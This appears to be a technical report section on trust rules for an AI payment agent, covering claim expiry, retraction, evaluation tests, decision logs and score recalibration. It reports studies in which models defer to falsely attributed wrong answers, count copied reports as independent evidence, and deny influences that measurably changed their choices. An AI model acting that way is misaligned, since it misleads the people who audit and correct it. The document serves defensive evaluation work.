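In a test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74 percent of unsafe behaviour. It slowed agents' work by 1.9 percent, which would add about 17 seconds to the payment agent's 15 minutes. But ActPlane cannot inspect the contents of files. Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,361 rules that software projects had written for their agents and found that 38 percent depended on file contents. About 45 percent were rules ActPlane can enforce, because they concerned commands, connections or the order of events. ActPlane can therefore ensure that the confirmation program ran, but not that the account number is right.

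### Holding and reversing actions

SafeFlow lets reversible actions go ahead and holds irreversible ones until it has checked the whole task. The payment agent can do the same by preparing the payment at 3:41 and sending it only at 3:55. Unlike holding a trade, this delay does no harm because the cutoff is fixed, and it gives the supplier 14 more minutes to reply.

An agent can also take more risk when a payment can be reversed. In the earlier example, an agent that could not check first should pay only if the possible loss was below 50. If the company expects to recover 60 percent of a mistaken payment, only 40 percent of the amount is at risk, and the limit rises to 50 / 0.4, or 125. But recovery usually depends on somebody noticing the mistake quickly, and a false record that confirms the payment makes that less likely.

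### Expiry dates

A stored claim can become false while nobody is looking at it, so the program needs a rule for when to check it again. The right age depends on what the agent wants to do with the claim. Suppose 5 percent of suppliers change their bank account each year. The chance that an account number is out of date after t years is then

p = 1 − 0.95ᵗ

Suppose also that a perfect check costs 1, declining costs 10, and a wrong payment costs θ. Paying without a check has an expected cost of pθ, while checking first costs 1 + 10p. Checking is therefore better once p exceeds 1 / (θ − 10):

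| Loss from a wrong payment | Check when the risk exceeds | Age of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | About 2 years |
| 100 | 1.1% | About 80 days |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | About 7 days |

These figures are invented, but they show why a single expiry date for every use would be too strict for small payments or too loose for large ones. The program can instead store the date of the last real check and calculate the risk when an agent is about to use the claim.

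An agent that copies the claim must copy that date too. Otherwise every summary makes the claim look new, as Monday's note did. Expiry also gives little protection against a claim that was false from the start, and checking it against the same directory will renew the error.

Comparing dates takes almost no time, but if a claim has expired, the agent may have to check it just before a deadline. The company can avoid most of this delay by looking up the next day's payments overnight and confirming any old account numbers then.

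### Retracting a false claim

If the supplier confirms at 3:50 that account A is right, the agent should pay A, but the false claim is still in the company's records. To retract it, the program has to find everything that relied on it. If every note and draft lists its sources, the program can trace the claim from the directory page to Monday's note, Tuesday's draft and the review.

It should then withdraw the note, cancel the draft and remove the review's approval. Some records may have other support. For example, if the draft's amount came from the supplier's own invoice, it can keep the amount when it removes the account number.

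If an agent has already read the note, the claim stays in its input even after the note is deleted. The program can restart the agent from a point before it read the note, but the agent must then redo its later work. Adding a correction to the input is faster but less safe, because the model may still give weight to earlier messages that repeated the claim.

There is little evidence on how well retraction works after a claim has spread. Xie and colleagues' claim graph sends bad messages back before other agents receive them, so their results mostly concern prevention.

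Finding the affected records should take well under a second if the program saved each record's links when it created the record. If the program has to reconstruct the links later, it faces the same problem with paraphrase as NeuroTaint. If it instead links each summary to everything the agent had read, one false page could make it withdraw a whole day's work.

Redoing the affected work takes longer, so at 3:50 the program should immediately block use of the other affected records, replace the account on today's payment, and leave redoing the rest until after 4:00. It should also list any earlier payments to account B. The program can't reverse those payments, so it should alert the staff, who can ask the bank to recover the money.

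## Testing and auditing the agent's trust rules

Withdrawing a false account number doesn't fix the rule that let it through. Before the agent handles real money, an evaluator can look for faulty rules by giving it invented cases and changing one feature at a time. Once the agent is in use, the company can compare the agent's recorded decisions with what turned out to be true.

### Setting up the tests

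For the payment agent, the evaluator could invent 300 suppliers so that the model cannot have learned any answers in training. Each case has a right account, a wrong account and several sources. The agent works with its usual tools, memory and clock, but sends payments to a simulated bank.

The evaluator first runs every case twice on identical input, because a model can respond differently each time. If 2 percent of decisions differ between the two runs, a later difference of 2 percent is weak evidence of a real effect. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* has no such measurement, so its smallest effects may be ordinary variation. One example is the 1.3 percent of correct answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed to match another AI assistant's supposed choice.

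The evaluator then runs five tests:

| Test | What changes | Result that signals a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Source swap | The source named for a claim | The agent follows a source with no better record, or ignores a much better one |
| Cue removal | One credibility cue | The action depends on a cue that anyone can fake |
| Reversed direction | Which account an influence favours | Equal pushes have unequal effects without good reason, or an effect goes the wrong way |
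| Copies | The number of reports from one origin | Copies add confidence, or independent reports do not |
| Deadlines | The time left, in all the tests above | The agent ranks the same sources differently, skips a worthwhile check or misses the cutoff |

### Swapping sources and removing cues

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* offers a useful design for the source swap. Each model answered a question without help, then answered it again after reading a sentence that attributed a wrong answer to a source. The study counted only questions the model had answered correctly the first time, which matters because GPT-5.4 gave the suggested wrong answer 21.4 percent of the time overall but only 10.1 percent of the time on those questions.

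The four models together changed 41.1 percent of their correct answers when a wrong answer was attributed to a subject expert, and 12.5 percent when it was attributed to most people. But when the expert's answer was right, accuracy rose from 49.2 to 84.9 percent. Following an expert is therefore not a fault in itself, and the evaluator needs a standard for how much influence a source should have.

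One way to get a standard is to state the source's accuracy. If a source is right with probability r and a question has four possible answers, its choice should change the log-odds of that answer by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero when r is 25 percent, the accuracy of a random guess, and negative below that. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found that small Qwen and Gemma models moved toward an answer even when its source was described as right 25 percent of the time, or never. The models moved away from the answer when the prompt stated that it was wrong. When the payment agent chooses between two accounts, the neutral point is 50 percent, so it has a clear fault if it consistently moves toward a source that is right half the time.

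When an agent fails this test, the evaluator should find out whether it misjudged the source or failed to use its judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate each source before they updated their answers. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with outside ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The size of their updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but only 0.089 with the outside ones. A developer can correct a bad rating by supplying the company's score, but if the agent does not use its ratings, ordinary code should weigh the sources instead.

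In cue removal, the evaluator replaces one cue at a time with a neutral phrase of similar length. Removing several at once would hide cases like the trading hoax, which failed when either its source or its urgency was missing. The agent should become more cautious when a record loses its valid signature, but not when an email loses its official-looking layout.

### Adding copies and shortening deadlines

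To test whether the agent treats copies as separate evidence, the evaluator gives it one, three and ten versions of the same report. In a test with 80 false claims about invented people, Metales and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent after one report and 71 percent after three reprints. For phi4, the share rose from 21 to 90 percent. Both models ignored a note that the reports were copies of a single story.

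Between the two conditions, Llama changed its answer on the same claim from not accepting to accepting in 52 cases, and never in the other direction. If copies had no effect, the chance of all 52 changes going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁵², far below one in a trillion.

The evaluator must also include independent reports, because an agent that ignores all agreement would otherwise pass. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares models with an exact calculation in which copies add nothing and partly dependent reports add some weight, but less than independent ones. It also notes that instructions about copying can make models give less weight to evidence that is not copied. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) tests eight situations in which agreement should not count, including reports that share an upstream source or come from the same family of models. The payment agent's evaluator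 could add a case in which three agents paraphrase the same directory page.

All of these tests should run with, say, 900, 120 and 15 seconds left, and again with 900 seconds left and a false claim of urgency. Some of the agent's decisions should differ between runs. For example, with 15 seconds left it cannot wait for a supplier's reply, so it should hold more of the large payments. But if it has read the same sources, a shorter deadline is no reason to prefer a directory to the registry.

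### Pushing in both directions

An evaluator who only tries to push the agent toward account B may miss how easily it moves toward A. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, developed a test for this. They ran each choice with no influence, with a sentence favouring option A, and with the same sentence favouring option B. They then calculated

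s(A) = log-odds of choosing A with the push toward A − log-odds of choosing A without it

and the same for B. The asymmetry is s(B) − s(A).

Suppose the payment agent has no preference between two accounts. A push toward A makes it choose A 70 percent of the time, while the same push toward B makes it choose B 55 percent of the time. Then s(A) is 0.85, s(B) is 0.20, and the asymmetry is −0.65. An evaluator who tested only the push toward B would find a change of 5 percentage points and might conclude that the agent was hard to influence.

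Blandfort and colleagues tested how models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, responded to influences such as a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result and a set of three example decisions. The tests covered decisions about which of two groups to save, questions involving stereotypes, and everyday dilemmas. On average, the influences changed the choice rate by 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 points when the researchers reran the baseline.

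Where models had shown no clear preference, 44 percent of the rescue decisions and 39 percent of the stereotype questions were easier to influence in one direction than the other. Correcting for the large number of comparisons lowered these figures to 43 and 29 percent. The everyday dilemmas showed much less asymmetry.

Some influences also backfired, moving answers away from the intended direction. This was true of 17.7 percent of the statistically clear effects in the rescue decisions and 10.5 percent of those in the stereotype questions. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, the share was about three quarters. If an evaluator averages the changes without separating them by direction, opposite effects could cancel out.

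It is sometimes acceptable for an agent to be easier to persuade in one direction than the other. On some stereotype questions, models were easier to move away from a prejudiced answer than toward it. A company may likewise want an agent that is easier to persuade to hold a payment than to send one, but the evaluator needs to record this aim before the test.

Reasoning weakened the effects of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65 percent in the rescue decisions and by 5 to 26 percent in the stereotype questions. But it more than tripled the effect of the example decisions in both tasks. The models' written reasoning suggests that they treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they should follow.

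These were forced moral choices, so the percentages may not apply to choices between sources. The result about examples is still worth testing on the payment agent, whose memory may hold several past payments to account B. An agent that resists a pushy email might still pay account B because it follows the pattern of those payments. The evaluator should therefore use the reasoning setting the company will use, and include misleading examples as well as misleading messages.

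### What the results can prove

A filter that does well in tests can still be wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose 10,000 urgent items arrive and 1 percent are false. The filter catches 90 percent of the false items and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the true ones:

false items blocked: 100 × 0.90 = 90

true items blocked: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Of the 585 blocked items, 90, or about 15 percent, are false. If the evaluator had used equal numbers of true and false items, as TaintBench does with its scenarios, about 95 percent of the blocked items would have been false. The evaluator should therefore report both error rates and recalculate this percentage for the share of false items the company expects.

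The filter may still be worthwhile. It cuts the share of accepted items that are false from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. It blocks 5.5 true items for every false one, so it reduces total harm if acting on a false item does more than 5.5 times as much harm as blocking a true one.

A perfect test score also proves less than it seems to. If an agent fails with probability f, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of this result is

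f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an agent has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about 100 failures in 10,000 payments. To lower this limit to 0.1 percent, the evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 situations worded ten ways each, and all ten wordings succeed or fail together, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5 percent. Even from 3,000 independent trials, the evaluator can learn little about an attack that none of them resembles.

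### What to record about each decision

After deployment, an auditor needs to know what the agent had in front of it when it decided. Suppose the supplier did not reply in time, a wrong payment would cost 30 and a late one would cost 10. The payment agent's log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier's account is A |
| Source | Registry entry with a valid signature, updated last week. Three directories list B but share one origin |
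| Score and its age | Registry 0.90, from 28 cases, last updated 12 days ago. Directories 0.70 |
| Time left | 900 seconds at 3:40, none at 3:55 |
| Checks made | Message to the supplier at 3:41, no reply |
| Checks skipped | Telephone call, because no staff member was free |
| Action | Paid A at an expected cost of 6, compared with 10 for holding the payment |
| Outcome | Empty until the supplier confirms receipt |

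The program should save the score as it stood when the agent made its decision, because an auditor who looks up today's score may blame the agent for ignoring something nobody knew at the time. The list of skipped checks lets the auditor distinguish a check the agent rejected for lack of time from one it never considered. The company should also save the agent's full input, the model's version and its settings, so that the auditor can rerun the decision.

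### Tracing what influenced the agent

The log shows what the agent read and did, including paying A, but not which item led to the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on this problem and separates evidence that supports a claim from information that influences an action. For example, a false note in memory can cause a payment without supporting it, while an accurate record in the input may have no effect.

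The program running the agent can record some links directly, such as which page a search returned. A person or another model has to judge whether the page supports the account number. To find out whether the page influenced the payment, the auditor needs to remove the page from the saved input and rerun the agent several times. If the registry entry and a saved note were each enough to produce the payment, removing only one will change nothing, so the auditor should also test removing both.

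Wang and colleagues argue that a more detailed log cannot replace this experiment. They advise recording each step, then spending the rest of the budget on replays and on a consistent procedure for judging support. This advice follows from their definitions, and they illustrate it with examples rather than an experiment.

None of the 25 entries in their review's catalogue of benchmarks covers the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to recovery. Researchers have established measures of whether evidence supports an answer and how often attacks succeed, but they have not agreed on how to measure a log's completeness. No protection against later editing was reported for the logging systems in the review. A company can add some protection by including in each log entry a hash of the previous one and keeping the latest hash where the agent cannot change it.

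### Auditing changes in belief

An auditor could also follow how an agent's confidence in a claim changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing each claim with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the reliability of its source. A language model proposes a change, the surrounding program verifies the evidence, and only then does the program save the change. The largest change it allows is

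B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r is the amount of pressure in the message (such as urgency or appeals to authority), and η is a setting. If η is 1 and u is 0.2, good evidence with little pressure (Q = 0.8, r = 0.1) can change a claim's strength by 0.58, while weak evidence with strong pressure (Q = 0.3, r = 0.7) can change it by only 0.07.

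When u rises to 0.8, the formula lets the same good evidence change the claim's strength by only 0.14, although new evidence should normally count for more when an agent is unsure. The formula also discounts a supplier's genuine warning if the supplier sounds alarmed.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on a GPT-4o-mini agent over four rounds of messages. The agent alone saved 74 of 240 unsafe changes. Adding a list of trusted sources reduced this to 24. With the full prototype, the agent saved none, though the confidence interval for that rate extends to 1.58 percent. The prototype also blocked none of the 219 legitimate changes. When Li and colleagues removed both the check for shared origins and the check for many small changes adding up, the number of unsafe changes saved returned to 74. They didn't remove the checks separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

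A separate test on deceptive requests with images shows that stricter settings can block more harmless cases. Li and colleagues chose each threshold using half of the harmless cases and measured false alarms on the other half. With one setting, unsafe responses got through in 6.7 percent of the deceptive cases, and the prototype blocked 3 percent of the harmless ones. With a stricter setting, unsafe responses got through in 1.8 percent of the deceptive cases, but the prototype blocked 18.7 percent of the harmless ones.

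Their simulations of manipulation are weaker evidence because they rely on assumptions about how beliefs change. Li and colleagues leave forged provenance and corrupted registries to future tests, so the prototype's perfect score does not cover tampering with the payment agent's main source.

### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

An auditor could ask the agent why it trusted the registry, but the answer is more text from the model and may not describe what caused the choice. In the study by Blandfort and colleagues, models often identified the sentence meant to influence them but denied that it had any effect. They did this in 78 percent of trials involving clear backfires, where the sentence had measurably pushed choices opposite to the intended direction. DeepSeek, however, acknowledged the influence in 92 percent of a small set of its backfires on the rescue decisions.

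A single explanation is also hard to check. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Luna as writing that it did not adjust a participant's reliability for race, gender or profession. An auditor can test this claim only by changing those details and comparing the reliability scores.

The auditor should therefore measure an influence before asking the agent about it. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models. Hints changed an average of 20 to 45 percent of answers, depending on the model. Only those answers could show whether a model's explanation would acknowledge the hint's effect. An explanation can still help the auditor decide which passage to remove first in a replay.

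### Recalibrating the scores

Recorded outcomes show whether the company's source scores are accurate. The program groups past claims by the score each source had at the time of the decision. Suppose 160 of 200 claims from sources with scores near 0.90 proved right. That is 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so scores near 0.90 are too high and the program should treat them as 0.80.

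This would change the payment decision. With the registry at 0.80 and the copied directories counted once at 0.70, the probability that account A is right falls from 0.79 to

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) ≈ 0.63

If declining costs 10 and the agent has no time to check, it should now pay only when the possible loss is below about 27, instead of about 50. Before using the correction, the company should test it on later outcomes that weren't used to calculate it. The company should also count copied claims as one outcome and, where it has enough cases, correct each kind of claim separately.

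The outcomes can give a distorted picture because the company may never find out whether the payments it held were correct. A source with an unfairly low score could therefore keep it indefinitely. To prevent this, staff can check a random sample of blocked claims after the deadline. In the filter example, a sample of 60 of the 585 blocked items should contain about 9 false ones. If it contains only one or two, the filter is probably blocking more true items than the company expected, or fewer false items are arriving.
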